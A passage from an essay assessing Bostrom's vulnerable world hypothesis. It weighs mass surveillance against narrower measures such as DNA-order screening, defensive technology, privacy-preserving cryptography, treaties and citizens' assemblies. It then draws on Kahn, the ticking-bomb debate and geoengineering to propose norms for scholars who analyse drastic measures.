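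The four quantities also depend on one another. A system with no gaps and no means of escape would remove more of the risk of devastation but would also be more useful to a tyrant, so anything that raises $r$ tends to raise $q$. If the regime did become totalitarian, $r$ might then fall. Caplan notes that people in such regimes are afraid to report bad news, and that Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. He adds that these regimes are good at dealing with dangers they take seriously, because they can devote all their resources to them. But if Ćirković is right about radicalisation, they would also have more attackers to stop.

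### Building it in calm

The argument so far assumes that $q$ is positive. Bostrom's best reply is that $q$ might be negative, because a system designed carefully in calm times could prevent a worse one from being built in a panic.

The reply can be right, but it needs the careful system to be a lot safer than the panicked one. Let $c$ be the chance that a crisis will lead to a panicked system, $a$ the chance that such a system ends in permanent tyranny, and $b$ the same chance for the careful system. A government that waits runs a risk of $c \times a$, because there may never be a crisis. A government that builds now runs the whole of $b$. Building early therefore reduces the risk of tyranny only if

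$$b < c \times a.$$

The careful system has to be more than ten times as safe as the panicked one if the chance of a crisis is 10 per cent, and more than twice as safe if the chance is 50 per cent. Bostrom's reply is therefore convincing only to people who already think a terrifying disaster fairly likely.

A carefully run surveillance system may not stay that way. In the 1930s, the Dutch authorities set up an unusually thorough population register for ordinary peacetime administration. It recorded people's religion, and after Germany invaded in 1940, the occupiers used it to find Jews. About three-quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands died, compared with about a quarter in France. Historians give several reasons for the difference, and the register is only one of them. Its designers had no harmful purpose, but they couldn't control who would inherit it.

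Bostrom grants much of this in an endnote. He writes that people might subvert a well-intentioned project while building it, and that its design flaws might not show until it had run normally for some time. He adds that even a system that worked perfectly and stayed uncorrupted could inspire other countries to build their own without the democratic safeguards. His calculation would then also have to include their citizens.

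Governments could also decide in advance, without installing a surveillance system, what they would do after a disaster, who would supervise the measures and when they would end. Frightened ministers would then have a plan with limits to follow. Such a plan wouldn't help against a danger that arrived within days, which is the case Bostrom finds most worrying. But it would reduce the risk of a badly designed crash programme, and nobody could use it to spy on dissidents.

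### Would a world state go looking for black balls?

The essayist Maxwell Tabarrok (2022), in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, argues that a global surveillance state would probably increase existential risk overall. He discusses only the risk of catastrophe because he thinks the harm to ordinary freedom is obvious.

Tabarrok points out that states have caused the events that came closest to devastating civilisation, such as the Mongol conquests, which may have killed more than a tenth of humanity, and the killings in communist China, the Soviet Union and Cambodia. None of these killed as much as 15 per cent of the world's population. But on Caplan's figures, a quarter of Cambodians died in three years under the Khmer Rouge. A world government with the same death rate would kill about two billion people, causing the kind of catastrophe it was set up to prevent.

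Tabarrok argues that even a world state sincerely devoted to protecting humanity would have a reason to crush dissent and find scapegoats for its failures, because it can't protect humanity unless it stays in power. He is applying an idea from research on AI risk called instrumental convergence: very different goals call for some of the same means, such as staying in existence and gaining resources. He guesses that at least 15 per cent of people would resist such a state, so executing them all would itself meet Bostrom's threshold. He has no evidence for the figure, and most governments that face widespread resentment don't kill everyone who feels it. But the incentive he describes is real, and Bostrom says little about how to keep a powerful world government to its purpose.

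Tabarrok's most original objection is that such a state would seek out black balls. Advanced weapons, killer drones and powerful AI would help it stay ahead of potential challengers, so it would develop them while stopping others from working on defences. The Soviet Union shows that a government can behave like this. It joined the treaty banning biological weapons in the 1970s but secretly ran an enormous programme to make them. In 1979 anthrax leaked from one of its facilities in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the authorities blamed the deaths on bad meat.

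Unlike the Soviet Union, however, a world state would have no powerful rival, and it would have little use for a plague or a hydrogen bomb against rebels living among its loyal subjects. Caplan expects a totalitarian world government to let science stagnate, since no other country could overtake it. The two predictions are compatible if the state neglected most research but kept working on tools of control. In that case, drones and AI would be a likelier danger than germs. Tabarrok's objection is stronger against a world where several countries each watch their own people. Those countries would still have enemies to deter, and their citizens would find it harder to expose a secret weapons programme.

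Tabarrok would rather rely on rapid, free invention. He supposes that every black ball has an antidote in the urn, such as a cheap vaccine for an engineered germ, and that the danger is drawing the black ball first. He is right that researchers who draw many balls at once have a better chance of drawing the antidote in time, but the effect is small. If the urn holds a hundred balls, including one black ball and its antidote, drawing one at a time gives a 50 per cent chance that the black ball comes out first. Drawing ten at a time lowers that chance to about 45 per cent.

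Faster invention would help more. If an antidote normally arrives 20 years after the danger, doubling the pace of invention cuts the wait to ten. That could save many lives if attacks were rare, but with the easy bomb, ten years would be long enough to lose every large city. It is also doubtful that every black ball has an antidote. People have had nuclear weapons for more than eighty years, and nobody has found a reliable defence against a large nuclear attack.

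## Can catastrophe be averted by less intrusive means?

Many measures restrict people more than free invention does but are much less intrusive than filming everybody. The mildest affect only a few thousand specialists. Others mainly cost money, and some would search everyone's data but let officials see almost none of it. None of them works against all of Bostrom's vulnerability types, so it matters which types each measure fails to address.

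### Guarding the supply of DNA

Building a virus from its genetic sequence requires DNA, which most laboratories order from specialist companies. A company can compare each order with the sequences of dangerous germs and check that the customer is a real laboratory. Honest customers lose a little privacy and perhaps a few days. In 2006 a Guardian reporter showed why these checks might be worthwhile by ordering a short, harmless piece of smallpox DNA, which a company posted to an address in London.

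Screening has improved since then, but it still has large gaps. Members of an industry consortium that has screened orders since 2009 say they have about 80 per cent of the world's gene synthesis capacity. But MIT researchers reported in 2024 that 36 of 38 suppliers had filled their disguised orders for pieces of the 1918 influenza virus. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft scientists reported that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that screening software missed many of them. After an update, the software caught about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to work.

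In most countries suppliers screen voluntarily. American rules issued in 2024 required people spending federal research money to buy only from suppliers that screened, but did not bind private buyers. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the rules within 90 days, and the deadline passed without a new version. Senators from both parties introduced a bill in early 2026 to require American suppliers to screen. The European Commission had proposed a similar requirement in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act. Britain's guidance of October 2024 was voluntary.

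Governments are stricter about laboratory staff, at least for germs on an official list. In the United States, the FBI checks everyone with access to listed germs and toxins, and employers must also judge whether people who handle the most dangerous ones are suitable. Such checks have mattered more since 2001, when letters containing anthrax killed five people. The FBI blamed a scientist at an Army laboratory who had worked with anthrax for years. Bostrom sees two weaknesses in this system. An attacker can look for a country with laxer rules, and the checks restrict access to samples of germs while information and technique increasingly matter more.

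He still thinks better vetting could make a real difference in the first few years after a dangerous discovery, while only trained biologists in certain laboratories can use it. That would give governments time to prepare more lasting measures.

Benchtop DNA printers could undermine these measures because their owners needn't order DNA from anyone. The Australia Group, about forty governments that coordinate their export controls, has agreed to control exports of machines that make long stretches of DNA, but an export licence doesn't restrict buyers in the manufacturer's own country. Bostrom's proposal to make DNA in only four or five places would largely solve that problem.

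These controls help against Type 1 attacks that need something scarce, but not against a bomb that can be made from common materials. They do little to prevent the first strikes of Type 2a, because governments can synthesize their own DNA, and nothing to prevent the gradual collective harm of Type 2b.

### Building the defences first

Protective technology requires even less of most people, although it needs funding. Bostrom's principle of differential technological development is to develop protective inventions before dangerous ones. This can help even if people will eventually invent everything, because a vaccine is much more useful if it is ready before the germ appears.

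Scientists who do dangerous research often say that somebody else would do it if they didn't. Bostrom replies that their work must bring the discovery forward by some amount, or it would be a waste of time and money. If a weapon poses a large risk every month until a defence is ready, delaying the weapon by even one month is very valuable.

Cremer and Kemp doubt that anyone can tell years in advance which unbuilt technologies will be risky. They also ask why speeding up and slowing down dozens of linked technologies should be easier than banning the most dangerous ones. Forecasting is a real problem, including for people who want to map dangerous technologies in advance. But nobody needs a detailed forecast to see that air filters are safer than bioweapons, and a ban is just the strongest way to slow a technology down.

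Their example of a successful ban is the 1976 convention against using environmental modification as a weapon, which followed American attempts to lengthen the monsoon over enemy supply routes in Vietnam. They say the convention seems to have curtailed further research. That is encouraging, but making rain was never a very good weapon, so states gave up little. The convention also allows peaceful cloud seeding, which China does a lot.

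Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, turned the principle into a political programme in his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023). He calls it d/acc ("d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential, and "acc" for acceleration). He wants people to build technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack, such as better ventilation, quick tests for new diseases and software that is very hard to hack. He distrusts plans that rely on one central authority to keep everyone safe. His programme is a direct answer to the argument for the surveillance necklace, because a defence that works against any attacker makes it less important to find the attacker.

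Disease shows how this could work. Suppose each person infected with a new virus would infect three others. If cleaner air halves the number of infections, and rapid tests prevent 40 per cent of the rest, each person infects

$$3 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.9$$

others, and the outbreak shrinks. Neither measure would have been enough alone, which is why it is misleading to test countermeasures one at a time. The defences would also work against natural epidemics and laboratory accidents, which cameras looking for plotters would miss. But measles infects 12 to 18 people for each case where nobody is immune, and the same two measures would leave a virus like that spreading quickly.

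Protective technology can also reduce Type-2b dangers by making the harmless option cheaper. The price of electricity from new solar plants fell by about 90% in the ten years to 2019, which probably did more to change people's choices than asking them to use less power. For Type-2a dangers, however, technology that protects one side can make war more likely, because a country with a good missile shield might feel safe enough to strike first.

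These defences also need funding. Nielsen points out that markets supply too little safety, because a firm that protects everyone can't charge everyone for it. He suggests taxing technologies that harm third parties, perhaps including an "AI danger tax", and says both Bostrom and Buterin leave the problem of incentives unsolved.

Buterin doesn't rely on defence in every case. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, he suggested a fallback for AI: the largest collections of chips would stop working unless several international bodies all signed a weekly renewal. By refusing to sign, these bodies could cut the world's computing power by 90 per cent or more for a year or two. This is much milder than the treaty Yudkowsky and Soares want, but it would still create the kind of central control that Buterin dislikes.

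### Searching without seeing

Averting some dangers may require searching through information about ordinary people. In a conference talk, Garfinkel (2018) compared two ways for a police officer to look for a bomb in a bag. The officer can open the bag and see everything in it, or use a sniffer dog and learn only whether there is a bomb. The owner can also hear whether the dog barks, so the officer can't easily lie about the result.

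Computer scientists would like to build digital equivalents of the sniffer dog, which can detect a bomb in a bag without revealing what else is inside. Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, define structured transparency as the extent to which a system follows preset rules about who may know what, when they may know it and what they may do with it. Bostrom had already mentioned the idea as a possible safeguard for a surveillance system. The essay *Security without Dystopia* offers it to people who think they must choose between invasive surveillance and going unprotected.

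Three problems make such rules hard to enforce by ordinary means. Once somebody has a copy of your data, you can't control what they do with it. One useful fact usually comes bundled with others; showing a driving licence to prove your age, for example, also reveals your address. And an inspector who checks for abuse has to see the data, so somebody must watch the inspector. The necklace has all three problems, because it would record the wearer's whole life to look for one kind of act.

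Garfinkel's best example concerns a robber who holds up three banks. The police want to know which phones were near all three. They could collect the records of every phone near each bank, which may mean tens of thousands of people, and look for a number on all three lists. Cryptographers have found a way to get the matching numbers and nothing else. A simplified version, with the permissions divided among the police, a court and a privacy commissioner, goes like this:

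1. The phone companies lock each list so that only the three bodies together can open it.
2. Each body in turn removes its part of the lock, scrambles every number with a secret of its own and shuffles the list.
3. A computer compares the three scrambled lists and picks out any entry that appears on all of them.
4. The three bodies jointly unscramble those entries, and no others.

The method depends on a kind of scrambling in which the order makes no difference. If $x$ is a phone number and the secrets are $a$, $b$ and $c$, each body can raise the number to the power of its own secret and keep the remainder after dividing by a very large prime. Then

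$$((x^a)^b)^c = x^{abc} = ((x^c)^a)^b.$$

The same phone number therefore always becomes the same scrambled entry, but nobody can feasibly recover the number without all three secrets. The police get one or two numbers, and they get nothing if the court or the commissioner refuses. The three could also agree never to unscramble a result with more than, say, ten matches.

SecureDNA already uses similar mathematics to screen DNA orders. The supplier learns whether an order matches a dangerous sequence but doesn't see the database of those sequences, and the people who run the database don't see the order. Hiding the database also keeps people from using it to find weapons.

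Both systems work because somebody has specified exactly what to look for, which nobody can do for a weapon that hasn't been invented. Structured transparency is therefore more useful against known Type-1 dangers than against unforeseen dangers.

### Who writes the list?

The mathematics behind the bank search would work equally well for finding people who attended three opposition rallies, while still protecting everyone else's privacy. Trask and colleagues accept this. They call their tools "morally agnostic" and say that people must always ask for whom a flow of information is ideal.

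"Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency" includes the power to change the rules, which it calls flow governance, among the things a system has to get right. Dividing the cryptographic keys among independent bodies helps, since a government would need several of them to agree before it could add protesters to the list of people being searched for. Garfinkel also describes a technique that lets an agency prove it is still following an approved procedure without publishing the details, which would make it much harder to change the procedure secretly. Software also won't look up a former girlfriend for personal reasons, which NSA employees did often enough to have a nickname for the practice.

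These safeguards don't bind a government that controls all the key holders. It could replace them, as President Trump removed three members of the American privacy board, or pass a law ordering them to cooperate. A key holder in another country would be harder to replace, and holders with the right to destroy their keys could at least shut the system down. But the government could then demand the original records from the phone companies.

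*Opacity as Constitutional Capacity* argues that the corrections that used to limit what states know about people now come late and are "increasingly bypassed" when governments buy data from companies. If that is right, a government might not even have to defeat a carefully encrypted system, which protects people only where the law also blocks easier ways to get information about them. The system is still much better than the necklace in one respect, because a later ruler who took over the DNA database would learn about orders for DNA rather than gain a camera on everyone.

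### Inspectors and assemblies

Under a treaty, states give up some freedom of action and admit inspectors, but private citizens needn't give up much. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has 193 members, and inspectors have confirmed the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons. Syria joined in 2013, but international investigators later concluded that its air force had continued to use chemical weapons. Still, most members have complied without a world government.

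Narrow treaties could reduce Type-2a dangers, which the measures aimed at individuals barely affect. But treaties now do less to reduce these dangers than they once did. Inspections under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, stopped in 2020, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Deudney's plan for nuclear powers to restrain one another would need much more trust than New START did.

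States resist inspection partly because inspectors could learn military secrets, and Garfinkel thinks structured transparency might reduce this obstacle. In one scheme for checking warheads, published in 2014, inspectors fire neutrons through a warhead to compare it with one they already trust. The owner secretly preloads the detectors so that a genuine warhead brings them all to the same level. The inspectors learn that the warhead is real, but not how it works.

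Somebody still has to decide which risks justify which measures. Cremer and Kemp want deliberative assemblies, and then a wider group of ordinary citizens, to consider policies on existential risk, because those citizens will bear the risk. They argue that diverse groups make fewer mistakes than small groups of similar experts, and that voters would veto plans to sacrifice them. They also note that citizens' assemblies on climate change have recommended far-reaching policies.

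A citizens' assembly can recommend a policy without being able to enforce it. In 2019 and 2020, 150 randomly chosen French citizens drew up 149 proposals on climate change. President Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter", but his government weakened or dropped many of them. Assemblies also have trouble with risks that involve dangerous information, such as how to make a plague, because their members shouldn't be told it. A frightened assembly might also vote for surveillance.

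Even so, assemblies could help with the weakest part of structured transparency by letting citizens decide which kinds of danger a system may search for, such as germs able to cause a pandemic, while specialists handle the secret details. If every new category required a new assembly and a public vote, a government couldn't quietly add protesters to the list. Assemblies would also be a democratic way to act on Bostrom's own point about preparing early, since citizens who made these decisions in calm times would be less likely to panic.

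### The demand for general protection

Bostrom supports many of these partial measures but argues that they are not enough, because they cover only some scenarios and may not last. Attackers may also look for whatever these measures don't protect.

Even partial measures weaken the case for surveillance, because they leave less danger for it to prevent. In the invented example from the discussion of permanent tyranny, surveillance was worth having because its benefit, 3 per cent of a devastation, exceeded its harm of 2 per cent. If narrower measures had already removed two-fifths of the danger, the benefit would fall to 1.8 per cent. Surveillance would then do more harm than good, even though the narrower measures fell far short of general protection.

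Bostrom's argument is stronger over a long enough period. If invention continues indefinitely and the urn holds a black ball that the partial measures don't cover, somebody will eventually draw it. But the necklace would have to keep working for that whole time too, and a system with a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing each year has a 63 per cent chance of failing at least once in a thousand years. The necklace also does little about accidents or first strikes, so it would be unfair to reject the narrower measures for giving incomplete protection when the necklace does the same.

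If scientists had good evidence that someone could soon build a weapon that needed no scarce materials and had no defence, it would be reasonable to ask for more than partial protection, since few of the measures here would stop it. But governments would then know something about the weapon, and could look for the preparations it required before deciding they had to watch everything.

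## What do scholars owe when they analyse drastic measures?

If scientists did find evidence of such a weapon, ministers would have little time to learn what mass surveillance involves, how it could go wrong and how to end it. The main reason to let scholars analyse measures that nobody should adopt today is that somebody would need to have worked this out already. A ban on the subject would silence only the people who publish their reasoning for others to check, while secret police and defence contractors could go on thinking about it. Authors also can't prevent every misreading, and if a careless newspaper summary were enough to condemn a paper, nobody could safely write about war or disease.

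Bostrom can't rely entirely on that last point. He uses the term "information hazard" for the risk that spreading true information will help somebody do harm, and he wants ethics committees to consider whether a biologist's findings might help bioterrorists. By that standard, a philosopher should consider whether an argument for surveillance might help a despot. The comparison isn't exact, because the argument would give the despot only an excuse, and he probably has others, whereas the biologist's findings could give a terrorist a new ability.

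Critics say that conditional analysis can do harm even if every sentence is true. An imaginary case can get people used to an idea they would once have rejected. Officials may repeat the conclusion and drop the condition. An author who describes the benefits in detail but leaves others to describe the costs has favoured the benefits, even if he says he is neutral. The first two complaints are about what readers and governments do, so earlier disputes are a better test of them than anything in Bostrom's paper.

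### Herman Kahn and nuclear war

Herman Kahn was a strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the US Air Force. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) he argued that some nuclear wars would be much worse than others, and that governments should prepare to survive one. One table matched American death tolls of 2 million to 160 million with economic recovery times of one to a hundred years. He suggested grading food by its radioactive contamination and giving some of the worst to people over 40 or 50, because they would probably die of other causes before the contamination gave them cancer.

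James Newman, who reviewed the book in *Scientific American*, called it "a moral tract on mass murder". Kahn replied in *Thinking About the Unthinkable* (1962) that refusing to study a danger doesn't remove it. He compared nuclear war to forced prostitution in Victorian England, which he thought had lasted partly because respectable people couldn't mention it.

The secret American war plan that the Joint Chiefs of Staff approved in December 1960 supports Kahn. It called for attacking the Soviet Union and China together, even if China had stayed out of the war, and its planners expected more than 250 million deaths. Outsiders couldn't criticise a plan they had never seen. Robert McNamara became defence secretary in January 1961 and, after briefings from RAND analysts, chiefly Kahn's colleague William Kaufmann, pressed for options that would spare cities. A critic could answer that a more limited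 war is also easier to start.

Kahn's effect on policy is hard to measure. He wanted a large programme of fallout shelters, and in July 1961 President Kennedy asked Congress for more than $200 million for civil defence. But a government panel had already recommended shelters in 1957, and by 1961 the Berlin crisis had frightened many people.

The critics are right that readers lose track of an author's purpose. Kahn described a "Doomsday Machine" that would automatically destroy all human life if an enemy attacked, and he did so to argue against building one. Stanley Kubrick put the machine in his film *Dr. Strangelove*, and people have associated Kahn with it ever since.

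Kahn also wrote at length about the harms of nuclear war and still missed what may be the largest. Scientists first published calculations of nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests around the world, in 1983. His estimates of recovery time left this out. Anyone who estimates the harms of a surveillance system that no country has tried will probably leave something out too.

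### The ticking bomb

In 1978 the philosopher Henry Shue imagined a fanatic who has planted a nuclear bomb in central Paris. It will go off before the residents can get out, and nobody can find it in time without torturing him. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Why Talk about Ticking Time-Bombs?* (2009) quotes the passage as an early version of the ticking time-bomb case. Shue conceded that torture might be justified in theory. But according to *Heaven*, an essay in the UCLA Law Review, he ruled it out in practice because officials could never be certain enough that they were in such a situation.

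Shue (2006), in *Torture in Dreamland*, put more of the blame on the example itself. It adds convenient facts, such as having caught the right man and getting the truth out of him in time, and leaves out inconvenient ones, such as the trained torturers a government would have to keep on staff to get quick answers. Luban (2005), in *Liberalism, Torture, and the Ticking Bomb*, similarly objected that the story has one decent official and one guilty prisoner, while real torture is an institution with its own training and lawyers.

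The legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele explains in *Hypothetical Torture in the "War on Terrorism"* that once the example has led a person to admit that saving enough lives would justify torture, the debate moves on to how many lives are enough. A government fighting terrorists can nearly always claim that the next attack would be enormous.

McMahan, in *Torture and Method in Moral Philosophy*, defends such examples well, calling the ticking bomb "an entirely respectable philosophical tool". Philosophers have used invented cases at least since Plato wrote about a ring that made its wearer invisible, and they do so to remove details that would distract from the principle being tested. McMahan also answers the objection about certainty by pointing out that police who shoot an attacker may be wrong about him too, yet few people conclude that police may never shoot.

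McMahan does think the usual version misleads people about *why* torture might be permissible. Suppose a captured terrorist has ordered his men to torture one innocent person, and the only way to find them is to torture the terrorist even more severely. McMahan thinks this could still be permissible. If so, the justification is the terrorist's responsibility for the danger, and it doesn't depend on the thousands of lives at stake in the usual version.

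His analysis makes the surveillance necklace harder to justify than readers of such scenarios might expect. Nearly everyone who wore one would have done nothing to create the danger, so a defender could appeal only to the number of lives at stake. The analysis also shows a limit of invented cases. They let a philosopher test a moral principle without considering who gives the orders and how often those people make mistakes, which are among the first things anyone needs to know to judge a surveillance system.

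The critics' best evidence is that governments have used ticking-bomb reasoning. In 1987 an Israeli commission led by Moshe Landau, a former president of the Supreme Court, concluded that interrogators could use "a moderate measure of physical pressure" on terrorism suspects. By 1998 the human rights group B'Tselem estimated that the security service was torturing at least 850 Palestinians a year. It is not plausible that there were that many ticking bombs, so the condition meant to justify the practice had almost disappeared. The Supreme Court ruled in 1999 that the service had no authority to use these methods, although interrogators could still plead necessity if charged.

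In August 2002 lawyers at the US Justice Department wrote a memo on how far CIA interrogators could go. They argued that self-defence might excuse torture, and quoted the legal philosopher Michael Moore, whose reasoning was much like McMahan's. These officials used a scholarly argument, but it is less clear that they needed it, because the memo offered several other defences and the government plainly wanted a defence. The department withdrew the memo in 2004. In 2014 the Senate Intelligence Committee reported that the CIA's coercive methods had never produced the kind of intelligence about an imminent attack that torture produces in the ticking-bomb story. The CIA disputed much of the report.

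Philosophers weren't the only source of the idea. Jean Lartéguy's novel *The Centurions* had popularised a similar scene in 1960, during France's war in Algeria. Politicians have kept using it. According to Philosophy Now's *Torture and Ticking Bombs*, Boris Johnson, Theresa May and two other senior British ministers raised such scenarios before a parliamentary committee to defend the possibility of authorising torture or other cruel treatment. In a blog post recommending Luban's essay, Lauren Gelman (2006) recalled a version about surveillance, in which American officials who wanted access to encryption keys kept asking what would happen if somebody kidnapped a little girl and the police couldn't decrypt the evidence.

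McMahan mentions that Michael Walzer published a ticking-bomb case in 1973 and that, as far as he knows, nobody objected. Philosophers then discussed the example in journals for almost thirty years before the attacks of 2001 made it urgent in Washington. Bostrom's paper is only seven years old, so even if nobody has misused it so far, that would be little evidence of what governments might do with it after a terrible attack.

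### Cooling the planet

Solar geoengineering means reflecting some sunlight back into space, most likely by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. Scientists had mostly avoided the subject until 2006, when Paul Crutzen, who had won a Nobel Prize for his work on the ozone layer, argued for studying it. Some colleagues thought he shouldn't publish, because the prospect of a cheap remedy might weaken efforts to cut emissions. Crutzen wrote that it would be best if emissions fell enough to make the remedy unnecessary.

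The fear is reasonable, but experiments give it little support. Christine Merk and colleagues (2016) let more than 650 people in Germany buy carbon offsets with real money, and those who had learned about the technique bought more than those who hadn't. Oil companies and finance ministers, whose reactions matter more, may respond differently.

Scientists' caution did not stop others from acting. In 2022 an American entrepreneur, Luke Iseman, released balloons of sulphur dioxide in Mexico, partly inspired by a science fiction novel. Harvard researchers had spent years preparing a small experiment and planned to test their equipment over northern Sweden in 2021, without releasing any particles. The Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous people, objected that nobody had consulted them. The researchers postponed the flight and abandoned the project in 2024. Iseman went ahead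 while the more careful group stopped, much as defenders of conditional analysis would predict. But the Saami had a fair complaint, and the researchers could easily have consulted them first.

No government seems to have used the technique to cool the planet. Britain set aside about £57 million in 2025 for research that includes small outdoor tests, while Mexico announced a ban after Iseman's balloon launches. Twenty years of open discussion have produced both research and restrictions. Researchers have also studied the technique's dangers closely. Cremer and Kemp describe one of them, "termination shock", in which a war or another disaster stops the spraying and the warming it had hidden arrives very quickly.

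### Have officials used Bostrom's paper?

Existential risk researchers have some influence on governments. Cremer and Kemp report that the UN Secretary-General referred to existential risks in a major report in 2021, that Boris Johnson cited Toby Ord while prime minister, and that the think tank Centre for Long-Term Resilience passes researchers' advice to the British government. They had good reason to mention any government that had cited Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis to justify surveillance, but they name none. This is weak evidence that no government has used the hypothesis this way, since officials can borrow an argument without citing it. But the American phone records programme and the surveillance platform in Xinjiang both began before Bostrom's paper appeared, so governments didn't need it to start mass surveillance. For now, the charge that his paper enables surveillance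 is a prediction, unlike the similar charge against the ticking bomb argument, which is supported by documents.

### Norms for authors

An author who says that a drastic measure would be necessary under some condition should say how likely that condition is. Bostrom's argument depends on this likelihood, but he gives no figure. He could fairly reply that a number would look more scientific than it is, which is Cremer and Kemp's complaint about Ord's one-in-six estimate. A rough range would still have helped, as would a list of findings that would raise or lower his estimate. For the camera necklace, the most important estimate is the chance of a weapon that only cameras could detect.

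Scholars should treat the harms of a drastic measure with the same care as its benefits. Under guidelines for reporting medical trials, researchers should report a drug's harms even if they ran the trial to measure its benefits. Bostrom's paper does badly by this standard. He tells a detailed story about cities destroyed by homemade bombs and another about the necklace working as its designers intended. He could have added one in which an elected government passes the necklaces on to a successor that jails its critics. His disclaimers are honest, but they don't give readers a comparable account of the harms.

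An author should also say what would make the measure wrong. In 2021 the US National Academies recommended that any programme of geoengineering research include "exit ramps", meaning criteria for ending it. Bostrom does this in part by limiting his argument to acts that nearly everyone opposes. But he presents safeguards as something a designer "could try", and names no circumstances in which surveillance would be impermissible in a vulnerable world. He could have said that no state should build a surveillance system if a narrower measure would be enough, or if no independent body could switch it off.

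Talks and summaries should be as qualified as the paper they present. Bostrom's TED talk mostly was, but the summary box on the paper's first page was not. A sensible rule is to include the condition and the reservations in any passage that people will read on its own. Critics who quote him should include them too.

The last norm is to involve people whom the measures would harm. Bostrom thanks 32 people for comments, as well as three referees and the audiences at several workshops. One of the 32, Peter Eckersley, had worked for years at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, so a defender of digital rights saw the argument. But many of the others worked on existential risk, AI or security. Bostrom couldn't have consulted everyone affected, but he could have asked a few people who had lived under heavy surveillance to read a draft.

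Outside advice also guards against a problem that Bostrom describes in a note, the "unilateralist's curse". If many people can each decide alone whether to publish something, someone who underestimates the harm will probably publish it. For example, if 20 scholars consider a harmful argument and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it safe, the chance that at least one of them publishes is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or 88 per cent. An author whose colleagues have decided against publishing something similar should therefore take their reluctance seriously.

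A scholar who moves from analysis to recommending a policy owes people more than a request for comments. One option is the citizens' assemblies that Cremer and Kemp propose. But consultation shouldn't give a veto to whoever objects first. The flight over Sweden would have released nothing, and people in much hotter countries, who might gain or lose far more from the research, had no say in whether it went ahead.

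### Do the norms burden one side?

Someone who favours drastic measures could object that these norms mostly bind people on their side. A columnist who opposes tighter laboratory checks can write about freedom without estimating how many people might die in a pandemic that the checks would have prevented, even though doing nothing can also be a drastic choice. The norms also make an argument longer and duller, so careful writers may lose readers to people who ignore the norms. And a hostile referee can always say that the costs deserved more discussion.

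Holding critics to the same norms would partly remedy the first problem. Bryan Caplan largely met them when he wrote about totalitarianism. He gave probabilities, admitted they were guesswork, and said when he would accept a risk of tyranny. Peter Thiel doesn't meet them when he warns of a world state, because he says very little about how likely it is or what he would accept if the danger were real. A critic who says surveillance will end in tyranny should say how likely that is and what evidence would change their mind.

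Some imbalance would remain, and it is partly justified. A population that accepts the necklace by mistake may never be able to take it off, whereas a government that wrongly decides to wait can usually build the system later. Bostrom's hypothesis is about the cases where it can't, so the heavier burden should fall on whoever's mistake would be harder to reverse, which won't always be the person who proposes a change. With laboratory checks, it is probably the person who opposes them, because a government can repeal a licensing rule more easily than it can undo the release of a virus.

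The problem of hostile referees is a reason to use the norms to criticise papers rather than to decide whether to publish them. If *Global Policy* had required Bostrom to weigh every harm before it accepted his paper, he might never have published it. Governments would still have kept buying surveillance cameras, and the public would have had one less argument about them to examine.
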